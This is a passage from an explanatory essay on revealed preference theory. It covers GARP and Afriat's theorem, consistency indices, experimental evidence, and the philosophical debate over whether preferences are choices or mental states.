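- If she chose soup, alpha would make it a choice from curry and soup. Curry is also a choice there, so by beta she would choose curry from all three as well.
- If she chose salad, the same reasoning would make soup a choice from all three, and therefore curry.

A complete and transitive ranking of a finite set has a utility function, and as before only the order of its numbers matters.

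This theorem needs a lot of data, because ten dishes make 1,023 menus. If some menus are missing, alpha and beta are too weak to guarantee that a utility function exists. Suppose we have only seen Ana choose curry over soup, soup over salad, and salad over curry. No utility function fits these choices, yet they violate neither condition, because both conditions compare a menu with a larger one that contains it, and none of her three menus contains another. A condition for incomplete records has to rule out such cycles directly.

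Another difficulty is that we normally see Ana take one dish, not all the dishes she would have been happy with. If she may pick any of several equally good dishes, a theorist can explain whatever she does by saying that she is indifferent between all the dishes. Prices offer a way to address this problem.

### What a purchase reveals

One week apples cost 2 and pears 1, and Ana buys 4 apples and 2 pears. The next week apples cost 1 and pears 2, and she buys 2 apples and 4 pears. She spends 10 each week, but the other week's basket would have cost only 8, so she seems to prefer each basket to the other.

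Let xₜ be the bundle she buys in week t and pₜ the prices that week. At those prices, any bundle x would cost pₜ·x.

- xₜ is directly revealed preferred to xₛ if xₛ would have cost no more: pₜ·xₛ ≤ pₜ·xₜ.
- It is strictly revealed preferred if xₛ would have cost less: pₜ·xₛ < pₜ·xₜ.
- It is indirectly revealed preferred to xₛ if a chain of direct comparisons leads from one to the other.

The strict comparison rules out the explanation that she is indifferent to everything. If xₛ would have cost less than xₜ, she could have bought it and spent the rest of the money on a little more of each good. Assuming that more is better, she would have preferred this larger bundle to xₛ, but she still chose xₜ.

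Three axioms use these comparisons:

- The weak axiom (WARP), which is Samuelson's rule: if xₜ is directly revealed preferred to a different bundle xₛ, then xₛ is not directly revealed preferred to xₜ.
- The strong axiom (SARP), which is Houthakker's: the same holds if a chain leads from xₜ to xₛ.
- The generalized axiom (GARP), which is Afriat's condition under Varian's name: if xₜ is directly or indirectly revealed preferred to xₛ, then xₛ is not strictly revealed preferred to xₜ.

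Ana's fruit violates all three. To see why Samuelson's rule was not enough, we need a third good. Here she buys bread, cheese and plums, in that order:

| Week | Prices | Bundle bought | Cost of week 1's bundle | Cost of week 2's bundle | Cost of week 3's bundle |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1, 2, 3 | 3, 0, 2 | 9 | 8 | 13 |
| 2 | 3, 1, 2 | 2, 3, 0 | 13 | 9 | 8 |
| 3 | 2, 3, 1 | 0, 2, 3 | 8 | 13 | 9 |

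She satisfies the weak axiom, because no two bundles were each affordable when she bought the other. But the first is revealed preferred to the second, the second to the third and the third to the first, so no utility function in which more is better can explain what she bought. Houthakker pointed out that earlier versions of Samuelson's approach could not establish whether a utility function exists, "except in the unrealistic case of two commodities".

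The strong axiom and GARP differ only in whether they allow ties between bundles. Suppose apples cost 2 and pears cost 1 in both weeks, and Ana buys 2 apples and 6 pears the first week and 3 apples and 4 pears the next. Both bundles cost 10. Her choices violate the strong axiom, which requires a single best bundle for every budget. GARP allows them, because she may like the two bundles equally.

### Afriat's theorem

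Samuelson and Houthakker assumed that the economist knows what a consumer would buy at all possible prices. Afriat (1964), in *The Construction of Utility Functions from Expenditure Data*, a discussion paper that became a journal article in 1967, needed only a finite list of purchases. His theorem states that the following are equivalent:

1. The purchases satisfy GARP.
2. There are a number uₜ and a positive number λₜ for each purchase such that, for every pair of purchases, uₛ ≤ uₜ + λₜ(pₜ·xₛ − pₜ·xₜ).
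3. There is a continuous, increasing and concave utility function that each purchase maximizes among the bundles she could have afforded.

"Concave" means, roughly, that further amounts are never worth more than earlier ones. In the second condition, uₜ is the utility of the purchase in week t, and λₜ is the utility of an extra unit of money that week. The right-hand side is an upper limit on the utility of xₛ, given how much more or less xₛ would have cost in week t than what she bought.

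Leaving ties aside, we can find these numbers as follows:

1. Order the purchases from best to worst, so that none is revealed preferred to one above it. GARP guarantees that this is possible.
2. Give the best purchase any u and any positive λ.
3. Take the next purchase down and choose a u low enough to fit under the ceilings from the purchases above it.
4. Every purchase above it was too expensive in the week she made this one, or the order would be wrong. Its extra cost is therefore positive, so a large enough λ raises this purchase's ceiling above the utilities of all those purchases.
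5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 until no purchases are left.

Afriat's utility function assigns each bundle the lowest of its ceilings. The bundle xₜ, which Ana bought in week t, gets utility uₜ because its ceiling for that week is uₜ and none of its other ceilings is lower. Any other bundle she could have afforded that week cost no more than xₜ, so its ceiling for that week is at most uₜ, and its utility is no higher than that of xₜ.

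Suppose Ana had instead bought 2 apples and 6 pears when apples cost 2 and pears 1, and 6 apples and 2 pears when the prices were reversed. She again spends 10 each week, but now the other week's basket would have cost 14. Neither basket is revealed preferred to the other, and she passes GARP. We can set both u's to 0 and both λ's to 1, which gives x apples and y pears a utility of:

U(x, y) = the lower of 2x + y − 10 and x + 2y − 10

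Both baskets have a utility of 0. In the first week she could afford only baskets with 2x + y of at most 10, so none had a utility above 0. The same reasoning applies to the second week.

Other functions also fit. If we set u for the second basket to 3, the function becomes the lower of 2x + y − 10 and x + 2y − 7, which gives 0 to the first basket and 3 to the second. If we set it to −3 instead, the first basket gets the higher utility. These two functions rank the baskets differently, so they are not just renumberings of the same ordinal scale. Ana's purchases therefore don't determine which of the two baskets she prefers.

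Ana's past purchases do restrict what she can buy next if her tastes stay the same. Varian (1982), in *The Nonparametric Approach to Demand Analysis*, showed how to test purchases, recover preferences and forecast demand without assuming a particular formula for utility. Suppose both fruits now cost 1 and Ana has 8 to spend. The first utility function predicts 4 of each, and the second predicts 5.5 apples and 2.5 pears. GARP allows anything from 2 apples and 6 pears to 6 apples and 2 pears. It excludes 1 apple and 7 pears, for example, because she could buy 2 apples and 6 pears for the same money. She chose that combination in the first week, when 1 apple and 7 pears would have cost only 9.

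Afriat's theorem implies that if a consumer's purchases fit any preferences in which, for every bundle, some slightly different bundle is better, they also fit a continuous, increasing and concave utility function (Dziewulski, Lanier and Quah, 2024, *Revealed preference and revealed preference cycles*). Purchases from ordinary budgets therefore can't show that the assumption of concavity is wrong, and a good fit is no evidence for it.

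### How serious is a violation?

A consumer's purchases either satisfy GARP or violate it, and one careless purchase is enough to violate it. In 1973 Afriat proposed a measure of how severe the violations are, which economists call the critical cost efficiency index. For a given fraction e, one bundle counts as revealed preferred to another only if the other would have cost at most e times what the consumer spent. The index is the upper limit of the values of e at which no violation remains. Each of Ana's original baskets of fruit would have cost 8 when she spent 10 on the other, so her index is 0.8.

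On one reading, she could have bought something just as good for 80% of the money. If her utility is the lower of 2x + y and x + 2y, both baskets have a utility of 8, and she could have got that much by spending only 8 each week. The index is based on whichever utility function makes her look least wasteful. If she just wants as many pieces of fruit as possible, she could have bought six pears in the first week for 6, so she wasted 40% of her money.

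Echenique (2021), in *On the meaning of the Critical Cost Efficiency Index*, notes that the index has become the standard measure of "irrational" behaviour in many empirical studies, and criticises how they interpret it. *Rationalizability, Cost-Rationalizability, and Afriat's Efficiency Index* (2024) replies that the index has a clear meaning as a measure of how nearly someone minimizes the cost of reaching her level of utility. Both positions are defensible if the index is taken to show the least money a person must have wasted, given her purchases. It does not measure how much she actually loses by her own preferences, since nobody knows her utility function.

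In 2011 Echenique, Sangmok Lee and Matthew Shum proposed the money pump index instead. A trader who knew Ana's habits could buy 2 apples and 4 pears for 8 in the first week and sell them to her for 10 in the second. He could also do the reverse with 4 apples and 2 pears if the prices kept alternating. He would make 4 on sales of 20, so the index is 0.2. In general, for a cycle in which she buys x₁, x₂, …, xₙ, each revealed preferred to the next and the last to the first, the index is:

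[p₁·(x₁ − x₂) + p₂·(x₂ − x₃) + … + pₙ·(xₙ − x₁)] / [p₁·x₁ + … + pₙ·xₙ]

If there are several cycles, the researcher takes the average. This average is very hard to compute for large data sets, although the largest and smallest values are easy to find (Demuynck and Hjertstrand 2019, *Samuelson's Approach to Revealed Preference Theory*).

The two measures can disagree. Suppose the first week's fruit would have cost 9.90 in the second week instead of 8. The efficiency index rises to 0.99, because if her budgets shrank by slightly more than 1%, she could no longer afford that fruit in the second week, which breaks the cycle. The money pump index is 2.1/20, or about 0.11, because it also counts the 2 she could have saved in the first week. If the fruit would have cost exactly 10, she would still violate GARP but have an efficiency index of 1. *Revealed Rationality* (Andrews 2026) proves that such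 ties almost never occur if the researcher draws prices at random from a continuous range and the shopper spends her whole budget without regard to the other rounds.

In 1985, Martijn Houtman and J. A. H. Maks proposed a simpler measure, the largest number of purchases that are consistent with each other. For Ana's fruit, that is one purchase out of two. The measure treats trivial and costly mistakes alike, so it is most useful when a researcher suspects that a few choices were entirely careless.

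### Tests that are hard to fail

A high score means little if almost anyone would get one. Suppose a shopper spends 10 in each of Ana's two weeks but picks a point on the budget line at random. The choices violate GARP only if each basket was affordable when the shopper bought the other. That requires buying at least 3⅓ of a possible 5 apples in the first week and at least 3⅓ of a possible 5 pears in the second. Each has a probability of 1/3, so the chance of a violation is 1/9, and a random shopper passes eight times out of nine.

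In 1987, Stephen Bronars proposed measuring the test's power as the probability that random choices fail it. This probability depends on how the budgets cross. If prices stayed the same while Ana's income rose, one budget would contain the other, and she would pass the test no matter what she bought. Household surveys can have this problem when incomes grow a lot and relative prices hardly change. An experimenter can avoid it by offering dozens of budgets that cross.

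Demuynck and Hjertstrand recommend reporting predictive success, which is the share of real shoppers who pass minus the share of random shoppers who would. If 95% of real shoppers passed Ana's two-week test, predictive success would be 0.95 − 0.89 = 0.06. If 80% passed, it would be −0.09, meaning that random shoppers would fit the theory better than real shoppers do.

People who don't maximize utility may follow a rule rather than pick at random. Someone who always spends half her money on apples and half on pears passes GARP at any prices, because that split maximizes u = xy. She may never have compared two baskets. Even a powerful test therefore cannot distinguish a person who weighs up what she wants from one who follows a rule, if the rule leads to the same purchases as maximizing some utility function.

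### How consistent are people?

Varian (1990), in *Goodness-of-Fit for Revealed Preference Tests*, calculated how far 38 consumers departed from maximizing utility and found that the departures were very small. He argued that for most purposes nearly optimal behaviour is as good as optimal behaviour.

The best-known large experiment is by Syngjoo Choi, Shachar Kariv, Wieland Müller and Dan Silverman, who in 2014 reported on 1,182 adults from a panel of Dutch households. In each of 25 rounds on a computer, participants divided a budget between two accounts whose prices varied from round to round, knowing that only one account would pay out and that each was equally likely to be chosen. The average efficiency index was 0.881, meaning that removing the violations required shrinking budgets by about 12% on average. Simulated random choices scored far lower. Younger people and those with more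 education or income tended to score higher. A score one standard deviation higher was associated with 15–19% more household wealth. This suggests that the index measures something relevant outside the laboratory, but it doesn't show that inconsistency makes people poorer.

Experimenters have found similar consistency with other goods. James Andreoni and John Miller gave 176 students budgets to divide between themselves and another person, and varied the cost of giving between rounds. Only 18 students violated the axioms. People can therefore be consistent without being selfish, since a utility function can include another person's money as well as their own. William Harbaugh, Kate Krause and Timothy Berry tested children with snacks and found that most seven-year-olds violated GARP, while most eleven-year-olds and university students did not. Alexander Cappelen and colleagues (2023) compared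 students at leading universities in the United States and Tanzania. A utility function fitted most of their choices fairly well, but the American students scored substantially higher for consistency, and the gap was much wider than on a standard test of cognitive ability. Researchers have also begun to give language models such budgets.

Violations are more common in real shopping. When Echenique, Lee and Shum applied their index to the supermarket purchases of 494 American households, about four-fifths violated GARP, although the sums a trader could have extracted were mostly small. Such data are harder to interpret than experimental data because tastes may change over two years, and a household may include people whose preferences differ but are each consistent. Demuynck and Hjertstrand describe a test for the second case. It checks whether the household's purchases, and the cost of what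 its members share, can be divided so that each person satisfies GARP. If they can, the household's violations do not show that anyone in it is inconsistent.

A researcher who sees only food purchases also has to assume that the household's preferences among foods don't depend on what else it buys. Economists call this weak separability. Researchers can test it if they have data on the other goods, but they usually assume it because they don't. Goods also often come in whole packets, so a consumer can't always spend her last few pence on a little more, and she can violate GARP even if she maximizes utility.

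### Choices under uncertainty

In the Dutch experiment, someone could pass GARP with choices that few people would defend. Dziewulski and colleagues give the example of a person facing two equally likely states. A payment of 1 costs 2 in the first state and 1 in the second. She spends 2 on a payment of 1 in the first state, though the same money would have bought a payment of 2 in the second. A single purchase can't violate GARP, so some utility function fits hers, but only one that treats the two states differently for no apparent reason. *Motives for Delegating Financial Decisions* (2023) uses a stricter efficiency index that also considers the mirror image of each choice, with the amounts in the two states swapped. Her choice falls short on this index because she could have bought its mirror image and had money left over.

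In 2015, Federico Echenique and Kota Saito showed how to tell whether any combination of beliefs and utilities could explain people's choices when the probabilities are unknown. Their result applies to people who buy monetary payoffs that depend on which state occurs.

Suppose a stall sells tickets that pay £1 if it rains tomorrow and tickets that pay £1 if it is dry. Ana pays in tokens:

| Day | Price of a rain ticket | Price of a dry ticket | Rain tickets bought | Dry tickets bought | Tokens spent |
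|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 1 | 4 | 2 | 10 |
| 2 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 8 | 19 |

She passes GARP. On day 1 she could not have afforded the second bundle, which would have cost 14. But if her beliefs and tastes are the same on both days, no probability of rain makes her an expected utility maximizer with a concave utility function. Let λ₁ and λ₂ be the value to her of one more token on each day, and let u′ be the value of one more pound. If she maximizes expected utility, the last token she spends on each kind of ticket must be worth the same, so:

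- Rain tickets: P(rain)u′(4) = 2λ₁ and P(rain)u′(3) = λ₂. A further pound is worth no more to her when she has £4 than when she has £3, so λ₂ is at least 2λ₁.
- Dry tickets: P(dry)u′(2) = λ₁ and P(dry)u′(8) = 2λ₂. A further pound is worth no more when she has £8 than when she has £2, so λ₁ is at least 2λ₂.

The two cannot both be true, since λ₁ and λ₂ are positive. On day 2 she had more to spend and rain tickets were cheaper, yet she bought fewer of them. The contradiction does not depend on the probabilities, so we cannot remove it by assuming she had different beliefs.

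Echenique and Saito's axiom generalizes this reasoning. It applies to any list of pairs of payments she bought in which the first payment in each pair is larger than the second, and each state and each purchase appears as often among the larger payments as among the smaller ones. This balance makes the unknown probabilities and λ's cancel out. Each pair has a price ratio, the price of the larger payment divided by the price of the smaller one, and the axiom requires that the product of these ratios never exceed 1. Ana's tickets violate it, because their product is (2/1) × (2/1) = 4. As Andrews states the theorem, purchases satisfy the axiom if and only if there are positive probabilities for all the states and an increasing, concave utility function for money such that every purchase maximizes expected utility.

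Concavity is a real restriction here, unlike in Afriat's theorem, because it rules out people who enjoy risk. Dziewulski and colleagues cite a later result by Matthew Polisson, John Quah and Ludovic Renou that doesn't require it. The axiom also assumes that a pound is worth the same to Ana in any weather. But the comparison she failed is only between amounts of money in the same weather, so she would fail it even if, like Mr Smith, she valued money more in one kind of weather than in the other.

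Echenique, Taisuke Imai and Saito developed a version of this stricter test that allows for small departures and applied it to three large experiments, including the Dutch one. They found many subjects whose choices were consistent with maximizing some utility function but not expected utility.

When someone does pass, her purchases may reveal little about what she believes. Suppose Ana had made only one purchase, of 2 rain tickets at a price of 2 each and 6 dry tickets at a price of 1 each. If she thought the probability of rain was above two-thirds, rain tickets would be better value despite their higher price, and she would have bought at least as many of them as dry ones. Her probability of rain is therefore at most two-thirds, but any lower probability above zero would also fit her purchase, with a suitable utility function. Savage's method located the same probability between 0.2998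 and 0.3008, but it allowed the theorist to ask her to compare any bets he could invent.

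## Objections to equating preference with choice, and the defence

Many economists think preferences are only patterns in what people choose or would choose, but most philosophers of economics reject this thesis. In *The Specter of Revealed Preference Theory*, Beck (2024) distinguishes it from the revealed preference research programme and from a thesis about evidence, whose strict form is that economists should consider only people's choices.

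Beck calls the thesis that preference is choice "behaviourism". Its rival, mentalism, holds that preferences are mental states that explain choices. This behaviourism applies only to economics. An economist who accepts it can still describe her own mind when she tells a waiter that she prefers red wine to white, as long as she uses the word "prefer" differently at work.

### Mindless economics

In 2008 the economists Faruk Gul and Wolfgang Pesendorfer published "The Case for Mindless Economics". Dietrich and List (2016), in *Mentalism versus behaviourism in economics*, find three claims in it. The first is that only evidence about choices should count in testing an economic theory. The second is that two theories that imply the same choices are the same theory. The third is that a theory should represent choices, ideally by treating people as maximizing something. The second claim would remove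 the puzzle about Ana's train, because the rival descriptions that fit her preferences would be one theory in different words.

Dietrich and List reply that no science fixes its evidence in advance. Physicists treated the Higgs boson as a theoretical entity until they found a way to detect it. A theory also need not be about its evidence, since archaeologists dig up pots to learn how people lived. Psychologists once restricted themselves to behaviour too, but gave this up after Noam Chomsky criticised B. F. Skinner's account of language in 1959. Children learning to talk hardly ever make certain mistakes that random trial and error would produce, which is hard to explain unless they have an innate capacity for language. Dietrich and List agree with Gul and Pesendorfer that economists should not try to reduce decisions to brain processes. But they distinguish the mind from the brain, so an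 economist can refer to a preference without describing any neurons.

These replies refute the thesis about evidence. If Ana's answers to a questionnaire help to predict what she will buy, an economist has no good reason to ignore them. Behaviourism remains tenable, because a behaviourist can treat the answers as evidence of what she would choose. Clarke (2016), in *Preferences and Positivist Methodology in Economics*, similarly defends the view that statements about preferences are shorthand for choices, but finds most of the doctrines that usually accompany it problematic.

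Thoma (2021), in *Folk Psychology and the Interpretation of Decision Theory*, gives a better reason for defining preference without reference to mental states. People choose from habit, impulse, duty or careful calculation, and psychologists disagree about how these work. If preferences are patterns of choice, one theory covers all these cases, as well as the choices of rats and pigeons, which researchers have modelled with some success. Beck answers that functionalism, Lewis's view of mental states, has the same advantage, because different inner workings can play the same causal role and therefore count as the same preference. Generality is thus a reason to avoid detailed psychology, but it does not favour behaviourism over every kind of mentalism.

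### The argument from belief

Sam eats a spoonful of wasabi paste because she thinks it is avocado. If preferences are choices, she prefers eating wasabi to leaving it, and an economist would wrongly predict that she will take a second spoonful. The philosophers Alexander Rosenberg and Daniel Hausman argued that nobody can infer preferences from choices without information about beliefs. That information would be unnecessary if preferences and choices were the same thing.

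Beck adds that many economic models contain a utility function and a separate probability function for the agent's beliefs. The utility function alone does not determine what the agent will choose, so it can hardly be just a description of her choices. The problem is hard to see in models of consumer demand, because they usually assume that shoppers know exactly what they are buying.

Thoma's *In defence of revealed preference theory* (2020) accepts that economists need to know about beliefs, but only to describe the options. On this view, Sam chose a spoonful of what she took to be avocado. Beck sets out Thoma's two conditions for describing an option. The description must be consistent with what the agent believes about the option, provided her beliefs are consistent with each other. It must also include any feature that affects her choices, meaning that she would sometimes choose differently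 if she believed it was absent. An economist who follows these rules has to find out what Sam believes but does not have to say what motivates her.

Beck replies to the second condition by asking why the description should include the flavour of the paste but not the pattern on the spoon. The obvious explanation is that Sam cares about flavour. If so, the features that pass Thoma's test are exactly those that matter to Sam's preferences, and other philosophers had already proposed describing options by those features. Beck concludes that Thoma still relies on information about motives, but under a different name.

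This shows why Thoma's rule works, but an economist could use the rule without knowing why. He could vary what Sam believes about the flavour and the spoon, and record which changes affect her choice. One can therefore coherently be a behaviourist about preferences without being one about beliefs. But this position gives up much of what made behaviourism attractive, as the philosopher Francesco Guala had pointed out, because Samuelson wanted to do without psychological concepts altogether.

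Hausman (2023), in *Subjective total comparative evaluations*, uses an example of Guala's to show a drawback of Thoma's proposal. Tony and Vince both eat at Pizza Bella Napoli. Vince likes it better than Pizza Vesuvio, while Tony prefers Vesuvio but wrongly believes it is closed. Under the proposal, they have made different choices, because Vince turned down Vesuvio and Tony thought he couldn't go there. An observer couldn't tell this by watching them, and asking Tony would mean relying on something other than choices.

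Hausman also objects that people can have preferences between alternatives they have never had to choose between. He has never had to choose between bran flakes and toast with marmalade, but he may still prefer one. Voters have preferences about who wins an election, though no single voter gets to choose the winner. In game theory, a player's best move often depends on how she ranks outcomes that only her opponent can choose between. Behaviourists usually answer that a preference is what someone would choose if she had the choice. Hausman replies that a hypothetical choice is not a choice, and that a disposition to choose toast if one believed it was available is already a mental preference.

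His objection refutes the view that preferences are the choices people have actually made. It is less clear whether every disposition to choose is mental, and much of the remaining dispute depends on this question.

### Can a pattern explain the choices in it?

If a person's preference is simply her choice, it cannot explain that choice. Saying that Ana took the curry because she prefers it would mean only that she took it because she took it. Ken Binmore, an economist who defends revealed preference theory, accepts this. He calls it a fallacy to think that people choose an option because it has more utility, and he also denies that they choose it because they prefer it. But economists often use preferences to explain choices, so critics argue that Binmore's account does not fit economic practice.

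Vredenburgh (2019), in *A Unificationist Defence of Revealed Preferences*, answers that an explanation can work by showing how one fact fits into a larger pattern. The economist Ian Little made a similar suggestion in 1949 when he compared a description of a consumer's choices to a map of England. Cartographers draw the map from the terrain alone, but Little thought it still explained the terrain. The comparison favours his critics, because a map can show that a river turns south at a certain town, and that other rivers nearby do the same, but not what made it turn.

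Vredenburgh (2023), in *Causal Explanation and Revealed Preferences*, goes further and argues that behavioural preferences can be causes. Here a preference is a disposition to choose in a certain way in certain circumstances. Vredenburgh's main example is Thomas Schelling's 1971 model of segregation, in which two groups, say dogs and cats, live on a grid:

1. Every animal has a threshold, which is the share of its neighbours that must belong to its own group.
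2. An animal whose neighbours meet the threshold stays where it is.
3. Any other animal moves to the nearest empty square that meets its threshold.
4. The process repeats until nobody wants to move.

If the groups are about equal in size and share a threshold below one third, the final pattern is random. If the threshold is above one third, the groups separate, even though an animal with a threshold of 40% would be content to live in a minority. On a common account of causation, the threshold is a cause because changing it changes the outcome.

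The model does not specify why the animals move. Some might hate the other group, while others might enjoy a mixed neighbourhood as long as they are not too outnumbered. Vredenburgh argues that the disposition explains segregation better than any particular motive could, because different motives would produce the same result. Behavioural explanations can also be good when psychology has little influence on behaviour, as when competition forces firms to maximize profit or fail. In other cases, a scientist cannot separate the agent's contribution from that of its surroundings. Herbert Simon, who studied decision-making, described an ant whose winding path across a beach reflects the complexity of the beach.

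This is a good answer, but to a different question from the one the objection raises. The dogs' disposition to move can explain why a town is segregated without circularity, because the town's layout and the disposition are different things. The disposition does much less to explain why one dog left its square, and Vredenburgh accepts that behavioural preferences may explain individual choices poorly.

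Beck tests the causal claim with the independence axiom. If Ana chooses coffee over tea, the axiom requires her also to choose a coin toss for coffee over a coin toss for tea. If the first choice caused the second, changing only the first should change the second. But if someone uses a trick to guide Ana's hand to the tea, whatever in her produces her choices stays the same, and she will still pick the coin toss for coffee. Changing both choices would require changing whatever produces them.

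That succeeds against anyone who thinks that one choice causes another, but it does not refute Vredenburgh, since altering a disposition could change both choices at once. Beck replies to such a move by asking how a behaviourist who accepts it still differs from a functionalist. Clarke argues in *Functionalism and the Role of Psychology in Economics* (2020) that there is no sharp line between the two positions. He thinks functionalist theories reduce to claims about which inputs lead to which choices, unless functionalists put unwelcome limits on what counts as a cognitive variable. This weakens the objection that only mentalists can offer causal explanations, but it does not restore the idea that preferences are just choices.

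### Choosing against one's own preference

In "Rational Fools" (1977), Amartya Sen tells of two boys who find a large apple and a small one. The first boy invites the second to choose, and the second takes the large apple. The first protests that he would have taken the small one. The second replies that the first has nothing to complain about, since he got the apple he would have chosen.

Sen thought the protest made sense. If the first boy would have taken the small apple out of sympathy, because he would have enjoyed the other's pleasure, he has lost nothing. But he may have thought taking the small one was the decent thing to do, even though the large one would have made him happier. Sen used the term commitment for cases where a person chooses something he expects to leave him worse off than an available alternative. A theorist who defines preference as choice cannot describe the boy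 as giving up what he would rather have had.

Hausman denies that preferring something means expecting to be better off with it. In his example, Abigail prefers that the Republicans win the Senate, although she is convinced that it will make no difference to her own interests. He defines a preference as a total subjective comparative evaluation. It is comparative because it ranks alternatives, and subjective because it ranks them as the agent understands them. It is total because it includes everything the agent finds relevant to the choice, including moral commitments. On this definition, the boy prefers, all things considered, to take the small apple, so he does not act against his preference.

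Some philosophers side with Sen. *A New Definition of and Role for Preferences in Positive Economics* (2017) defines preferences as "overall" evaluations, which are only one influence on behaviour. Under this definition, someone can do her duty even when she prefers not to, and an economist can cite the duty as a separate cause.

Part of this disagreement is about what "preference" means. Hausman calls his definition a choice about how to build models, useful for prediction but poor for understanding how people deliberate. Under either definition, the boy has one ranking of the apples by how much he would enjoy them and another by what he is prepared to do, and we need both rankings to explain his protest. His choice could reveal only the second. Similarly, the consistent gifts of the students in Andreoni and Miller's experiment do not show who enjoyed giving and who felt obliged to. Sen's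 argument therefore succeeds against anyone who wants to infer motives from choices, even if economists are free to use "preference" as Hausman does.

### Indifference and inability to compare

Ana has two job offers, one from a bakery in Lyon and one from a botanical garden in London, and takes the one in Lyon. The same choice could have come about in three ways: she may prefer the Lyon job, she may be indifferent and have tossed a coin, or she may be unable to compare two such different lives and have picked one because she had to answer by Friday.

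The small-improvement test can help. Someone improves one of the jobs slightly, say by £50 a year, and asks Ana to choose again, before she has committed herself. Then he restores the original pay and improves the other job instead:

| Ana's attitude | Lyon, or London with £50 more | London, or Lyon with £50 more |
|---|---|---|
| Clearly prefers Lyon | Lyon | Lyon |
| Indifferent | London | Lyon |
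| Cannot compare them | either | either |

If she turns down the extra £50 in the first choice, she isn't indifferent between the jobs, because if she were, she would have taken the money. But she might either prefer Lyon or be unable to compare the two. If she turns down the money both times, choosing first Lyon and then London, a fixed preference can't explain her choices either, because she would have to prefer Lyon to London with the extra £50, and London to Lyon with the extra £50. As long as her tastes haven't changed between the choices, she must be unable to compare the jobs.

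The test can reveal an inability to compare but cannot rule it out. Ana might choose Lyon both times just to be done with the matter, and her choices would then look like a clear preference. A slight preference for Lyon can also look like indifference if it is worth less to her than £50, so the bonus has to be small.

A behaviourist could define inability to compare as turning down both bonuses, but that would leave out the Ana who sticks with Lyon. It would also miss Thoma's distinction between being unable to compare two options and not having compared them yet. Hausman holds that people who cannot compare two options cannot choose between them on the basis of reasons, but Thoma points out that someone may lack a preference only because they have not yet made the comparison. Another week's thought would help that person but not someone who is unable to compare, even if both make the same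 choices on Friday. If every forced choice counts as a preference, Aumann's theory of incomplete preferences has almost nothing to describe, which seems a good reason not to count choices that way.

### Coffee, tea and an important meeting

Thoma's main argument for behaviourism starts with an example. One morning she drinks coffee and the next morning tea, although both are in the house. Her flatmate can easily explain the switch by saying that she prefers the taste of coffee but wanted to stay calm for an important meeting on the second day. She isn't indifferent between the two, because on each day she would have chosen the same drink even if he had misplaced it and she'd had to look for it.

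If the options are just "coffee" and "tea", no consistent strict preference fits both mornings, so a decision theorist has to add the meeting to the description of the options. To cover other mornings, he may also have to add how good the coffee is, whether the milk is running out, whether she is late, and whether she wants to impress a tea drinker who is present. The preferences in his model are between these long descriptions. An ordinary desire, such as wanting the taste of coffee, has a much simpler object and applies on many mornings.

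Thoma concludes that a preference in decision theory is not an ordinary desire, and she sees little reason to think it is any other kind of mental state. In her example, she is half asleep on a normal day, thinks of coffee and makes some. She has not formed a view on having coffee on a day with no meeting, enough milk and no one to impress. If there had been a meeting, the thought of it would have stopped her. Thoma thinks it is simpler to say that she arrived at a choice than that she weighed everything unconsciously and arrived at a preference.

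She adds that such preferences would explain very little anyway. If a child swaps one trading card for another and says "because I preferred it", we still don't know whether the new card was prettier or completed a set. To find out, we look for what the child's swaps have in common, and we can do that whether preferences are mental states or patterns of choice.

Hausman replies that actual choices are no more finely described than desires are. Thoma merely drank coffee one day and tea the next, and a theorist who had worked out how meetings affect her choice would still fail to predict that she would choose tea for a sore throat. He argues that any model leaves out some circumstances, which is a problem only if they matter for the model's purpose. This is a fair answer to the claim that behaviourism handles detail better, but it doesn't show that people form the attitudes Thoma doubts they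 have.

Beck offers a way to avoid relying on such attitudes. Economic theory, rather than everyday talk of desires, could determine what role a state must play to count as a preference. The whole mechanism that leads Thoma to choose coffee on quiet days and tea on busy ones would then be her preference, even though she is not conscious of most of it. To answer the charge that this explains nothing, Beck imagines an economist who sees her only on quiet days and gives coffee a higher utility than tea on every day. This utility function fits all her choices so far but is wrong about what produces them, because it rules out a mechanism that responds to meetings. So attributing a preference to her in this sense tells us something about the causes of a large set of choices, though not much about any one of them.

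The example works well against anyone who identifies preferences with past choices. But a behaviourist who refers to dispositions can agree that the function is wrong, since it implies that Thoma would choose coffee before a meeting. Thoma is right that a utility function over detailed outcomes is not a list of ordinary desires, and that we have to infer those desires from it. But her argument from simplicity shows only that some predictions don't require an underlying state, not that there is no such state to describe.

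### Dispositions and regret

Guala rejects both labels. He thinks preferences are dispositions to choose that depend on beliefs, and that they can have different causal bases in different agents, including committees, animals and robots. Hausman now finds this persuasive and concedes that his mentalism is an account of human preferences only. He still thinks that in people the disposition is a state of mind that combines with belief to cause choice.

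Guala's dispositions meet most of each side's requirements. They exist before anyone chooses, so they avoid the problem of the toast and the bran flakes, and they don't require Thoma's agent to have considered every possible breakfast. Dietrich and List could accept these dispositions as mental states wherever they play the right causal role. But they don't provide a way to learn an agent's motives from her choices alone.

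In another of Guala's examples, neither Tony nor Vince gives money to the neighbourhood Christmas fair. Tony keeps his money because he thinks nobody else will contribute, and he is sorry that the fair won't take place. Vince hates Christmas fairs and wouldn't contribute no matter what the others did. A behaviourist can describe the difference, since Tony would contribute if he expected his neighbours to and Vince would not. But, as Beck points out, a mentalist can also explain why Tony's regret is evidence of this difference before any neighbour has given anything. Tony regrets the loss of the fair because he wanted it to happen. A behaviourist could learn from experience that people who express regret tend to contribute later, but would have to treat the connection as an unexplained regularity.

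## How the description of outcomes decides whether choices are consistent

Thoma's choice of coffee one morning and tea the next looked inconsistent until the description of her options included the meeting. In *Internal Consistency of Choice* (1993), Amartya Sen argued that judging whether a person's choices are consistent always requires referring to something outside those choices, such as her aims, values or norms. He called the idea of purely internal consistency "essentially confused".

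### The last apple

*External Norms and Rationality of Choice* (Bossert and Suzumura, 2008) quotes at length one of Sen's examples, in which a dinner guest sees one apple left in the fruit basket. She would like it, but takes nothing because it would be rude to take the last one. If there had been two apples, she would have taken one.

If the options are just "nothing", "this apple" and "the other apple", her choices violate condition alpha, because she would choose this apple from the longer menu but not from the shorter one. No utility function over the three options fits, since this apple would have to be both better and worse than nothing. But suppose we describe the outcomes as "taking an apple and leaving one", "going without" and "taking the last apple", and she ranks them in that order from best to worst. Then we can give them utilities of 2, 1 and 0, and she picks the best available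 outcome both times.

The second description seems right, but her two choices don't show that it is. A guest who had never heard of the rule might have made the same choices on a whim. The second description is right for the polite guest because she cares about manners.

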